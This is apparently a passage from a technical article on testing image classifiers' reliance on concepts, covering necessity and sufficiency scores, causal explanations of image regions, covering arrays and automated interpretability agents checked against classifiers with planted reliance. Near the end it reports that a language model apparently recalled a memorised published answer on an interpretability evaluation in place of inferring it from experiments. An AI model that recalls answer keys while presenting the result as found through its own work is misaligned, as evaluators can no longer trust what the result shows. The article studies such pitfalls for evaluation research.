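The average concept effect, the mean change when the tester switches brown on, is 0.5 for both classifiers. Brown raises the share of cups that get the answer from 0 to 0.5 under the joint rule and from 0.5 to 1 under the either-or rule. If the tester reports only the average effect, readers can't tell which rule a classifier follows.

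A formula in Tian and Pearl's paper explains why the effects are equal. The share of all images in which brown decides the answer is

P(C = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(C = 0, Y = 0) × PS,

which is 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the joint rule and 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 for the either-or rule. This share equals the average concept effect as long as adding brown never takes the answer away from an image.

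On the same assumption, the tester can recover both probabilities from the two averages. If m₁ is the share of cups that get the answer with brown and m₀ the share without it, then

PN = (m₁ − m₀) / m₁ and PS = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀).

These formulas also assume that brown cups don't differ from other cups in anything else that affects the classifier's answer, such as how often they have handles.

If brown sometimes removes the answer, the averages don't determine how often it produces it. Suppose 70% of cups get the answer with brown and 50% without it. Brown might produce the answer for 20% of the cups and never remove it, or produce it for 50% and remove it for 30%. Tian and Pearl prove that 20% and 50% are the limits, so the probability of necessity is between 0.29 and 0.71. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives such limits for causes and effects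 with more than two values, such as colour when a cup could be brown, white or blue. Medical researchers often have to accept this uncertainty because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. But someone testing a classifier can run it on both versions of each photograph and count how often brown produces or removes the answer.

### How the scores depend on the images

The average concept effect and both probabilities depend on the pool of images. Suppose 90% of the cups have handles, still independently of colour. The pool then has 180 brown cups with handles, 180 cups with handles that aren't brown, 20 brown cups without handles, and 20 cups with neither feature.

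| Score for brown | Handles on half the cups | Handles on 90% of the cups |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rule: necessity | 1 | 1 |
| Joint rule: sufficiency | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Joint rule: average concept effect | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Either-or rule: necessity | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Either-or rule: sufficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Either-or rule: average concept effect | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The classifiers are the same, but brown now looks almost unnecessary under the either-or rule and almost sufficient under the joint rule. The average effects differ, but an effect of 0.1 still wouldn't identify the rule, because the joint rule would also produce it if only a tenth of the cups had handles.

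The either-or classifier's sufficiency score of 1 now comes from only 20 photographs, so the true exception rate could be as high as 14%. If every cup in the pool had a handle, every cup would get the answer, and the tester would have no images for measuring sufficiency.

A published score for necessity or sufficiency therefore means little unless the pool's make-up is also given. Reporting the results for each combination of features is better. For example, "Brown decides the answer for cups without handles and never for cups with them" is true of the either-or classifier in both pools, and readers can use it to work out what would happen in a third.

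### Redundant features

The original photograph shows a brown mug with a handle. Under the either-or rule, the classifier answers "coffee cup" if the object is brown or has a handle, so its answer stays the same if someone only recolours the mug or only removes the handle. A tester who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the answer depends entirely on these two features. Alavi's count of changed answers often failed for the same reason.

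Adding features one at a time can miss a joint rule, just as removing them one at a time can miss an either-or rule. If the tester starts from a white cup without a handle and the classifier requires both brown and a handle, adding only one of them will not produce the answer.

The remedy is to make all four versions of each photograph: with both features, with each one alone, and with neither. The tester can then calculate the interaction between the two features, which is

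f(both) − f(brown only) − f(handle only) + f(neither),

where f is 1 if the classifier answers "coffee cup" and 0 otherwise. The result is +1 for the joint rule (1 − 0 − 0 + 0) and −1 for the either-or rule (1 − 1 − 1 + 0). With scores in place of yes-or-no answers, it is zero if the two features simply add up.

### Testing combinations without testing all of them

If each of k features can be on or off, there are 2^k combinations. The five features of the coffee-cup photograph give 32 versions, so 50 photographs would require up to 1,600 images, and someone should check each one. Ten features give 1,024 versions per photograph, and twenty give more than a million.

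A program that masks image patches can test more combinations than a person editing photographs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) computes joint and either-or effects between patches from all 2^n masked versions of an image with n patches. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) looks for a short list of such effects that reproduces a network's output on every masked version to within a set tolerance. A short list is easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of versions to run. The 2026 paper also masks patches inside one of the network's early layers, which a behavioural tester can't do.

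Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. They often use a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any t of the settings. With three features and t = 2, four pictures are enough:

| Picture | Handle | Brown | Visible coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no |

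Any two feature columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no. This approach avoids more tests as the number of features and values grows. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which some combinations are impossible, and 9 of the 34 possible combinations cover every possible pair of values.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing image classifiers. It cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. That figure may not hold for neural networks, whose scores can depend on many features at once. The paper also notes that an array covering all combinations of t features can miss a failure that requires more than t, and it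 recommends adding random tests.

The guarantee also depends on what the tester counts as a separate factor. *M³-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, points out that if the altered picture is one factor and the altered question is the other, covering all pairs means testing every combination. If the kind of alteration and its strength are separate factors, a much smaller set of tests covers all pairs, but it may miss problems that appear only when three or four factors take particular values.

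Covering arrays are better at finding surprising labels than at identifying rules. Suppose one classifier labels a picture "coffee cup" if it has at least one of the three features, and another does so only if it has at least two. Both give that label to pictures B, C and D but not to A. To tell the classifiers apart, the tester needs a picture with exactly one of the features, which the array doesn't include. A practical compromise is to run the array first, set aside features that seem to make no difference, and then test every combination of the two or three that remain.

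### Graded scores and the choice of threshold

A classifier returns scores, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as the answer "coffee cup". Suppose the coffee-cup score is 0.2 for a cup with neither feature, 0.5 for a cup with only brown or only a handle, and 0.8 for a cup with both. With a threshold of 0.4, either feature is enough, so the classifier appears to follow an either-or rule, and the necessity of brown in the balanced pool is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, both features are required, so the classifier appears to follow a joint rule, and the necessity of brown is 1.

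Each feature adds 0.3 whether or not the other is present, so their interaction is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.

Taking the label with the highest score as the answer still applies a threshold, but one that varies from picture to picture. A score of 0.5 for "coffee cup" is enough if the next-highest score is 0.3 for "bowl", but not if "bowl" scores more than 0.5. The highest score is the right criterion for predicting what the classifier will answer in use. To show how the classifier combines features, the tester should report the mean score for each of the four combinations and whether the rule changes with the threshold.

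### An early application to faces

*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) estimated both probabilities for a classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. It used 200 faces generated by StyleGAN2, which turns a code into a face. A small second network learned to change the code so that the face gained or lost one of the six attributes tested: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, a moustache, youth and maleness.

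Each attribute has a natural direction of change, so increases and decreases were measured separately. Necessity was measured by how often the change made the classifier switch to "unattractive" on faces it had classified as attractive. Sufficiency was measured by how often the change made it switch to "attractive" on faces it had classified as unattractive.

They first tried the method on a simple formula that predicts attractiveness from the six attributes alone, to compare the scores with the formula's known weights. The scores broadly matched the weights. Maleness, moustaches and baldness had negative weights, and increasing any of them often made a face lose its attractive label. Youth and heavy makeup had large positive weights, and increasing them was the most effective way to gain the label.

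The results for the actual classifier were similar. Adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to remove the label, and adding makeup or making the person look younger was most likely to add it.

The edits often changed other attributes too. Alipour and colleagues present this partly as a strength, because attributes also go together in real faces, but they list the failure to separate the attributes' effects as a drawback. If making a man bald also makes him look older, the necessity score for baldness includes some of the effect of age. The comparison with the formula can't rule this out, since a side effect on age would also change the formula's prediction. The editing network learned the attributes from another classifier's labels rather than from people's, so the "baldness" it adds may not be quite what a person would call baldness.

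### Exact definitions for parts of an image

Covering part of an image is much easier than removing an attribute from a face. Several researchers have therefore defined necessity and sufficiency for groups of pixels, which a program can show or hide exactly.

The definitions come from a theory of what it means for one event to have caused another. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, call a group of features an actual cause of an answer if it meets three conditions:

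1. The image has the features and the classifier gives the answer.
2. Changing these features changes the answer, possibly while some other features stay fixed at their actual values.
3. No smaller group of these features would do.

This definition handles redundancy well. For a brown mug with a handle under the either-or rule, brown alone fails the second condition, because the answer stays the same without it. Brown and the handle together meet all three conditions, so the pair is the cause and brown is part of it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election in which one vote is enough to win and two people vote for the candidate. The two votes together made the difference, although neither did by itself.

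The theory also measures how much each part of a cause contributes. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a feature's responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that includes it. Brown has a responsibility of 1 under the joint rule and 1/2 under the either-or rule, whereas removing one feature at a time would have given it 1 and 0 under the same rules.

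Chockler and Halpern define an explanation relative to a given set of images. It is a smallest group of features that produces the answer in every image in the set. In addition, whenever those features and the answer occur together, at least one of the features must be part of an actual cause of the answer. Brown and a handle together are the only explanation under the joint rule, while each is an explanation by itself under the either-or rule.

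Chockler and Halpern argue against an earlier definition of an explanation, using a photograph of a cat as their example. A classifier might recognise the cat from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. Each pair seems a perfectly good explanation, but the earlier definition accepts only all three pairs together.

Few features produce an answer in every image, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which they grade with two numbers. Among images that have both the feature and the answer, alpha is the share in which the feature is part of a cause of the answer. Beta is the share of all images that would get the answer if given the feature. In the balanced pool of cups, brown has an alpha of 1 under both rules, because alpha also counts the cups where a handle alone would be enough under the either-or rule. Its beta is 0.5 under the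 joint rule and 1 under the either-or rule.

Beta can be high just because most images get the same answer. In Chockler and Halpern's example of a brain tumour classifier, nearly all scans from the general population are healthy, so the classifier answers "no tumour" for almost any pixel value, and a single pixel can score highly as an explanation. They suggest using scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both numbers to be very close to 1. The probability of sufficiency avoids part of the problem by counting only images that didn't get the answer to begin with.

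### Sufficient, necessary and complete parts

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, turn these ideas into measurements of single photographs. Their program hides pixels by setting them to zero. They define four kinds of part, each of them minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of its pixels would do:

- A sufficient part gets the original label when everything else is hidden.
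- A necessary part changes the label when it alone is hidden.
- A complete part is both sufficient and necessary.
- A 1-complete part is complete and also gets the same score as the whole photograph.

If revealing more of a picture never makes a classifier drop a label it has given, every necessary part of the picture must overlap every sufficient part. Otherwise, hiding the necessary part would leave a sufficient part visible, and the label wouldn't change. A photograph with many separate sufficient parts therefore has large necessary parts, because each necessary part must include some of every sufficient part.

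Finding these parts exactly would take far too long, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them with a program called ReX. Kelly and colleagues explain that ReX divides the image into four pieces, tests combinations of hidden and visible pieces, and keeps those that preserve the label. It then splits the pieces further, and repeats the whole process from many different starting divisions. Pixels that often appear in successful combinations rank highly, and ReX reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again. The number of classifier runs grows with 2 to the power of the number of pieces per step (four), rather than 2 to the power of the number of pixels.

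Kelly and Chockler tested two convolutional classifiers and one attention-based one on three collections of photographs. The part of an image sufficient for the classifier to produce its label took up about 4% of the image on average. A 1-complete part, which matches the classifier's score on the whole photograph, took up about 53% on average.

The size of the sufficient part depends heavily on how the program ranks the pixels. With a ranking from LIME, another explanation method, it averaged about 14% instead of 4%. The ranking made less difference to the 1-complete parts, which averaged 53% to 59% across the three methods compared.

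The 4% figure also depends on checking only the label and ignoring the score. A ResNet50 labelled one photograph "wash basin" with a score of 0.60, and gave the sufficient part the same label with a score of only 0.04. With a thousand labels, 0.04 can be the highest score, but it is weak evidence that the classifier recognised a basin. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a minimum score, as a fraction of the score for the whole image. A complete part of the same photograph scored 0.757, more than the whole photograph, and hiding that part changed the label to "toilet seat".

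Showing more of an image can also change a classifier's label from correct to incorrect. A classifier labelled a photograph of a ladybird correctly from a small part, but revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. It labelled the whole photograph correctly. A part that is sufficient with everything else hidden may therefore not be sufficient when some of its surroundings are visible. Kelly and Chockler's stricter definition requires the part to be sufficient with different surroundings.

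### Several sufficient parts in one photograph

Redundancy also occurs in real classifiers, where a photograph can have more than one sufficient part. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) studied VGGNet, a convolutional classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and looked for the smallest groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image was blurred or blacked out.

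A beam search can find sufficient groups of patches without testing all 2 to the power 49 combinations, which would be impossible. It starts with a few promising patches, tries adding different patches to them one at a time, keeps only the highest-scoring groups, and repeats until some groups pass the threshold. For about 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient group of ten or fewer patches, which is at most about a fifth of the image.

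The widest search found at least two sufficient groups with no patch in common in about 18% of the photographs. When two groups could share one patch, the figure was about 31%. These are probably underestimates, since a beam search doesn't try every combination. (The paper also gives an average of 1.87 separate groups per photograph, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 79% of photographs had only one.)

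A tester who examines only one sufficient part can miss a serious problem. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening describe a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet50 labelled "racket". Two of the sufficient parts their program found included some of the racket and scored about 0.23. Another showed part of the player's shorts and none of the racket, and scored 0.25. A tester who saw only a part that included the racket might have concluded that the classifier recognised it.

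They also criticise Shitole and colleagues' threshold, because a group of patches can pass it for a label that isn't the classifier's top answer, and a low enough threshold would let almost any group pass. They instead require the group to get the same top label as the whole photograph. This test also has a weakness, as the wash basin shows, so it seems best to require both the same top label and a reasonable score.

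Knowing several sufficient groups of patches also helps people predict a classifier's behaviour. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to photographs with some areas covered. Seeing several such groups, and what happened when patches were missing from them, raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%. Ordinary heatmaps, which mark the important areas of an image in a single map, did not significantly improve it.

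### Combining the two notions

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for a small set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. For each candidate set, it calculates two errors. The sufficiency error is the difference between the score for the whole image and the average score when only the set is kept and random values fill in the rest. The necessity error is the difference between the average score without the set and the average score when the entire image is random. The method then looks for the set with the lowest

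α × (sufficiency error) + (1 − α) × (necessity error),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, not Chockler and Halpern's alpha. A weight of 1 considers only sufficiency, and a weight of 0 only necessity.

On brain scans with several bleeds, sufficient sets marked one or two bleeds but never all of them, since one clear bleed was enough for the network to detect bleeding. Necessary sets included at least part of every bleed. Weighting sufficiency and necessity equally gave almost the same result as the necessary set. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might think that the network had missed the other bleeds.

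"Necessary" has an unusual meaning here, in that hiding a necessary set must lower the score to what the network gives an uninformative image, which was about 0.64 in this experiment. If the cut-off for reporting a bleed were 0.5, hiding the whole set would not change the answer, so Kelly and Chockler would not call the set necessary.

The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. In another experiment, on a network that detects smiles, the sufficient set was the mouth. When a generator filled in a new mouth to match the rest of the face, it kept producing smiling ones, because the eyes and dimples still suggested a smile. The score stayed high, so the mouth did not count as necessary. This result reflects how facial features occur together as well as how the network behaves, since the network may rely heavily on the mouth and have scored the face highly because the new mouth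 was also smiling. The necessary set also included the eyes and dimples, and after the generator replaced all of these, about half the faces no longer smiled.

An inpainting program could draw a new handle where the tester cut one out, so here too the tester has to check that the edit worked.

### Writing a class as alternative sets of objects

A sufficient part is a patch of one photograph, whereas a claim about a concept covers many photographs. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, bridge this gap by using named objects instead of patches. Their method works on photographs in which people have already outlined and named each object, such as "bed" or "wall":

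1. For each photograph, the program blurs everything except a chosen set of objects and runs the classifier. A set is sufficient if it keeps at least 95% of the original score.
2. A beam search finds the smallest sufficient sets, adding one object at a time.
3. The program then picks the set that is sufficient in the most photographs of the class, removes those photographs from the list, and repeats until it has covered them all.

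The result is a list of alternative sets, each containing one or more objects. For "bedroom", it begins with a bed (26% of the photographs), a wall and a bed (25%), a wall and the background (7%), a wall and a sofa (5%), and a wall alone (4%). Both "a bed" and "a wall and a bed" are on the list because a bed alone was not enough in some photographs, although in ordinary logic the first would make the second redundant. The list describes which sets were enough in which photographs, so it isn't a rule that the classifier follows everywhere.

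For two of the classes, "street" and "bedroom", about 20 alternatives covered roughly 85% of new photographs. Vasu and colleagues also checked the lists by keeping or removing the listed objects. The table shows the average remaining score as a share of the original.

| Photographs | Classifier | Only one sufficient set kept | All listed objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | VGG-19 (convolutional) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
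| Scenes | ViT-B (attention-based) | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Objects and their parts | VGG-19 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Objects and their parts | ViT-B | 0.96 | 0.34 |

The scores with only one set kept are high partly because a set had to keep 95% of the score to be listed. The removals are more informative because they show that the listed objects are also largely necessary as a group. This is more true of the convolutional network than of ViT-B, which keeps about a third of its score from things that aren't on the list.

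Vasu and colleagues also built a single ordered list for all the classes. Its predictions matched the classifiers' answers for 74% to 76% of new scenes, but for only 50% to 53% of the photographs of objects and their parts. They describe the best result as explaining about 85% of the model's behaviour, apparently by dividing 76% by the model's accuracy of about 90%. But they compared the list with the model's answers whether or not those answers were correct, so 76% is the fairer figure.

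Blurring may have made some sets look more sufficient than they are. A blurred bed is still a large, pale rectangle in the middle of a room, so "a wall alone" may mean a wall and a blurry bed. Vasu and colleagues plan to erase objects by inpainting instead. Their search also assumes that revealing more objects rarely lowers the score, which isn't always true, as the ladybird example shows.

### From parts to concepts

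Suppose the region around the handle in the original photograph is sufficient for the classifier to answer "coffee cup". That region contains a curved shape, brown pixels, a glossy highlight and a patch of table seen through the loop. Any of these could be responsible, so the result doesn't show which concept the classifier responds to. To find out, the tester can keep only that region visible and edit it, for example by making the handle white or straightening it into a stick of the same colour.

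Naming the regions, as Vasu and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. A list that includes "bed" shows that the pixels inside the outlines of beds matter, but the classifier might be responding to the pattern of the bedding. Some sufficient parts are so small that a person couldn't recognise anything in them. Hiding a patch also can't isolate a property that has no region of its own, such as brown or a mug's overall shape.

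Part-level tests are most useful for showing which parts of an image are unnecessary. If the classifier still outputs "coffee cup" with the saucer and table hidden, neither is necessary for that label in that photograph. If it outputs "coffee cup" with only the table visible, the cup isn't necessary either, and the tester should edit the table next.

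## Automated testing by AI agents, checked on planted reliance

In the tests described so far, a person looks at each result and decides what to edit next. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs and act on the results, can do this instead. It then reports a conclusion such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in classrooms". Such a conclusion can sound convincing even if it is wrong, so researchers first need to try the agent on classifiers whose reliance they already know.

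### Building a classifier with planted reliance

Researchers can plant reliance through training. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) describes a classifier for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) trained on images in which the label "no pneumothorax" had a correlation of 0.7 with the presence of supporting devices. But a network may not learn the intended reliance. Goyal and colleagues' network did not use colour, even though colour matched the label for 90% of the bars it was trained on.

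Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assembling each classifier from two existing networks. A bird detector that relies on beaches works like this:

1. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects named in a text, looks for a bird. If it finds none, the classifier returns a random score between 0 and 0.1.
2. If it finds a bird, SigLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text, checks for a beach.
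3. If there is a beach, the classifier returns Grounding DINO's score unchanged. Otherwise it returns a reduced score.

A number α between 0 and 1 sets the size of the reduction, but the paper describes it inconsistently. According to the main text, the classifier multiplies the score by α when the attribute is missing, and a higher α means stronger reliance. Both can't be true, since multiplying by 0.9 would hardly change the score. The appendix reports that accuracy falls as α rises, which fits the second statement, but it also labels α = 1 as "no discount". A poster by Li and colleagues gives a formula that agrees with the way they describe their results:

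score without the attribute = (1 − α) × detector's score.

If Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.80, the classifier therefore returns 0.80 when the bird is on a beach. When the bird is anywhere else, the classifier returns 0.40 if α is 0.5 and 0.08 if α is 0.9. With α at 0.9, a bird in a forest scores about the same as a picture without a bird.

The benchmark contains 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of reliance: five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as a kite flying), and four kinds of person appearing with it (female, male, young or old). For the attributes of people, a face classifier called FairFace replaces SigLIP. One of the 130 detects cups and relies on their being ceramic. Another 30 reverse a common association, such as a suit detector that gives higher scores to suits worn by women.

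### From classrooms to children

The agent that Li and colleagues tested on this benchmark is SAIA, short for Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 that also accepts images. It works in rounds:

1. SAIA looks at existing images that score highly and lists features that might explain the scores.
2. It writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, run the classifier on them and display the scores.
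3. It revises the list and runs more experiments until it settles on a conclusion.
4. A separate copy of the language model receives the conclusion and writes descriptions of 20 new images. All 20 contain the target object. If the conclusion is right, ten should score high and ten should score low.
5. An image generator draws the 20 images, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' mean scores are far enough apart, SAIA stops. If not, it gets the images and scores back, along with ten high-scoring real images, and begins another round.

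SAIA gets each failed conclusion back with instructions that attribute it to "a fellow scientist", presumably to make the language model more willing to reject it. SAIA runs for at most ten rounds and returns the conclusion that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Most runs take two to four rounds. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

In one run, the target was a teddy bear, and SAIA first concluded that the classifier relied on educational settings. The poster shows six of the images SAIA used to test this conclusion. Three bears in educational settings scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and three bears elsewhere scored 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. The bear that scored 0.41 should have scored high if the conclusion was right, but it scored lower than all three bears elsewhere.

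SAIA compared the images again and found that bears with a child scored highest, while educational settings without people scored only moderately. It made the child its main hypothesis for the next round. The benchmark includes a teddy-bear detector that relies on young people, which is probably the one in this example. Classroom pictures often contain children, so the child was a confounder that had made the classroom look important.

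In a run on a suit detector, the agent similarly started with "corporate settings" and ended with the correct answer, men. In the final check, the poster's three examples of men in suits scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and the three images that should have scored low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

### How well the conclusions matched

Li and colleagues graded each conclusion with a predictiveness score. They generated ten images that should score high if the conclusion was right and ten that should score low. They used a threshold to sort the classifier's scores into high and low, and calculated the share of the 20 images that matched the prediction. A conclusion unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would match about half of them.

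One baseline was MAIA, an earlier agent from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA also generates and edits images to test its hypotheses, but it doesn't check its conclusion on new images and start again. Shaham and colleagues mostly used it to describe single units inside networks. They tested it on 85 artificial units with known behaviour. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only if another was present. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73% of comparisons with Milan, an older method that only looks at high-scoring existing images, and in 53% of comparisons with human experts who had the same tools.

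For a fair comparison, Li and colleagues gave MAIA the same tools and language model as SAIA. The other baselines were a Milan-style method and ten independent MAIA-style runs, from which they kept the conclusion with the highest predictiveness score. They also scored the correct descriptions to see how high a score could be.

SAIA's average score rose steadily over the rounds and approached the score of the correct descriptions. It ended well above all three baselines for both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, though it was lower for the weaker reliance.

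Some of this improvement is to be expected, because SAIA keeps trying until it passes a test that is nearly the same as the predictiveness score. The most useful comparison is with the group of ten MAIA-style runs, which also gets many attempts and a choice of the best one. SAIA still did better, so learning from failed conclusions seems to help more than just trying again.

But a high predictiveness score doesn't prove that a description is correct. If the image generator usually draws men when asked for corporate settings, the description "corporate settings" will predict a suit detector's scores even though the detector relies on men. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4, another language model, compare the descriptions with the correct answer. With α at 0.9, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the correct answer than the baseline's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on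 the baseline. The preference was weaker with α at 0.5.

These are modest gains over the 50% expected by chance. A rate of 60% could mean that SAIA's description was clearly better for a fifth of the classifiers and no different for the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The comparison doesn't show how often SAIA was right, because GPT-4 only chose the closer of two descriptions, and both could be right or both wrong.

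### Joint and either-or rules

The 130 classifiers each have one planted attribute. Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two planted attributes each, using five pairs of attributes. For each pair, such as "wooden" and "on a beach" for a bench detector, one classifier follows a joint rule and the other follows an either-or rule.

| Rule | Agent | Found neither attribute | Found one | Found both |
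|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Joint | MAIA | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either-or | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Either-or | MAIA | 60% | 40% | 0% |

SAIA was tested on only five classifiers per rule, so its 80% and 20% success rates are four successes out of five and one out of five. If SAIA were equally good at both kinds of rule, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in five. But the way SAIA decides to stop is also a reason to expect a gap.

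Suppose SAIA concludes that a bench detector relies on wood, which is half of the right answer. The check generates ten wooden benches and ten that aren't wooden, and two benches in each group happen to be on a beach. In this invented example, a bench scores 0.80 if it satisfies the classifier's rule and 0.08 if it doesn't.

| Classifier's rule | Mean score, wooden benches | Mean score, other benches | Gap |
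|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden and on a beach | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Wooden or on a beach | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Under the joint rule, eight of the ten wooden benches score low, so the conclusion fails and SAIA has to look for what is missing. Under the either-or rule, all the wooden benches score high and most of the others score low, so the conclusion passes and SAIA stops without finding out about beaches.

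This depends on beaches being rare in the generated images. If eight benches in each group were on a beach, the gaps would swap, so "wood" would pass under the joint rule and fail under the either-or rule. For a coffee-cup classifier that relies on brown and handles, the missing feature might well be common, since an image generator will probably give most cups a handle. SAIA could then stop too early under a joint rule.

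Li and colleagues think SAIA probably did poorly on the either-or classifiers because it stopped after finding the first attribute. That is probably only part of the explanation, since in their own results SAIA found exactly one attribute in only one of the five classifiers and neither attribute in three.

Redundancy can explain those three failures, because a wooden bench on a beach still scores high when only its material or only its setting is changed. SAIA concluded that the bench detector gave higher scores to "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something that often occurs with one of the attributes.

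A better procedure would continue the search after a conclusion passes. Once SAIA has found "wood", it could generate only benches that aren't wooden, in many different settings, and look for any that still score high. Li and colleagues propose something similar, a branching search that makes the agent look for further attributes. This would make the agent less likely to stop too early, but it would still have to find the first attribute, which requires removing features in pairs as well as one at a time.

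### Planted rules and learned habits

The planted rules are simpler than anything a network is likely to learn. The attribute is either present or absent, and its absence always reduces the score by the same proportion. A trained classifier might rely slightly on wood and the angle of the light and more on sand, with each effect depending on the others. SAIA may therefore perform worse on trained classifiers than it did on the assembled ones.

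The answer key is also incomplete. Grounding DINO is a trained network and probably has biases of its own, such as giving higher scores to large, central objects. If SAIA correctly reported one of these biases, the report would be wrong according to the key. SigLIP can also misjudge whether an image shows a beach, and the classifier inherits the error.

Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on a ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, that had learned to recognise four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. MAIA examined 50 units in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier built on those 22 units was right on 83.7% of test pictures with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network. A standard statistical method that chose 22 units from the same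 data reached 75.7%. This suggests that an agent can distinguish learned reliance on a background from reliance on the dog, although MAIA needed access to the network's internal units.

Answer keys for trained classifiers can be uncertain too. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for learned reliance using gradients, which measure how a small change inside a classifier affects its score. Their method found the known cues in classifiers of coloured digits and of birds on land or water. In a face classifier, the features that affected its decisions only partly matched the gender labels that researchers usually treat as the answer. Either the method missed part of what the classifier relied on, or the classifier had learned something other than gender as the annotators labelled it.

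### Guesses and image generators

SAIA can only test features that its language model proposes, so it can miss the right one even when the proposals are varied. Li and colleagues report that the hypotheses for a single classifier differed from one another slightly more than the correct answers for all 130 classifiers do (average similarity 0.073, against 0.094).

SAIA's instructions also help it by narrowing the search. They tell the language model to consider settings, age, gender and technical properties such as lighting, and they include two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards at the beach. White and beaches are both among the planted attributes. If a classifier relies on something less familiar, the same hints could steer SAIA away from the answer.

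A language model may also guess the right answer without learning much from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model than SAIA's, which was used to explain parts of language models. Claude appeared to have memorised the published answer for at least one of the six tasks, and it could infer others from superficial cues. It did no better overall when it designed its own experiments than when it looked once at a fixed set of results.

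SAIA can't have memorised answers for newly built classifiers, but it could easily guess that a tie detector responds more strongly to ties worn by men. The classifiers with reversed associations are a good control for such guessing because the obvious guess is wrong. SAIA scored lower on these than on the ordinary versions, though its scores still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the language model's existing associations probably explain the lower scores.

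The image generator may also be partly responsible, since it almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". Li and colleagues tested the effect of this on a tie detector that relies on men. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's requests with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right answer at every setting, but it took more rounds when more of the pictures showed men, because the score gives little sign that men matter when nearly every picture shows one.

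In another experiment, the image generator received a blank request half the time, so it returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials, and usually ignored the bad pictures or edited a real photograph instead. Unrelated pictures are easy to recognise, though. If the generator drew a "metal" bench that looked like painted wood, the error would be much harder to spot.

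Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid both the guessing and the generator. Their method is for networks that match images to text. It ranks a collection of real images by how well they match a word, such as "person", and uses another model to write a caption for each. It then checks which features the captions mention more often for the top-ranked images than for the whole collection. The captions contain errors, but these matter less than one might expect. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a share h of the images that have it and a share f of those that don't, then on average

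measured difference = (h − f) × true difference.

The errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as h is larger than f. This assumes that h and f are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest.

One network ranked images of smiling people higher for "person" in two separate collections of faces. Across several networks, 14 of the 15 associations that were significant in the first collection had the same direction in the second. But the method compares existing images, so lighting or age could explain the apparent effect of a smile. It is better suited to finding associations that an agent can then test by editing images.

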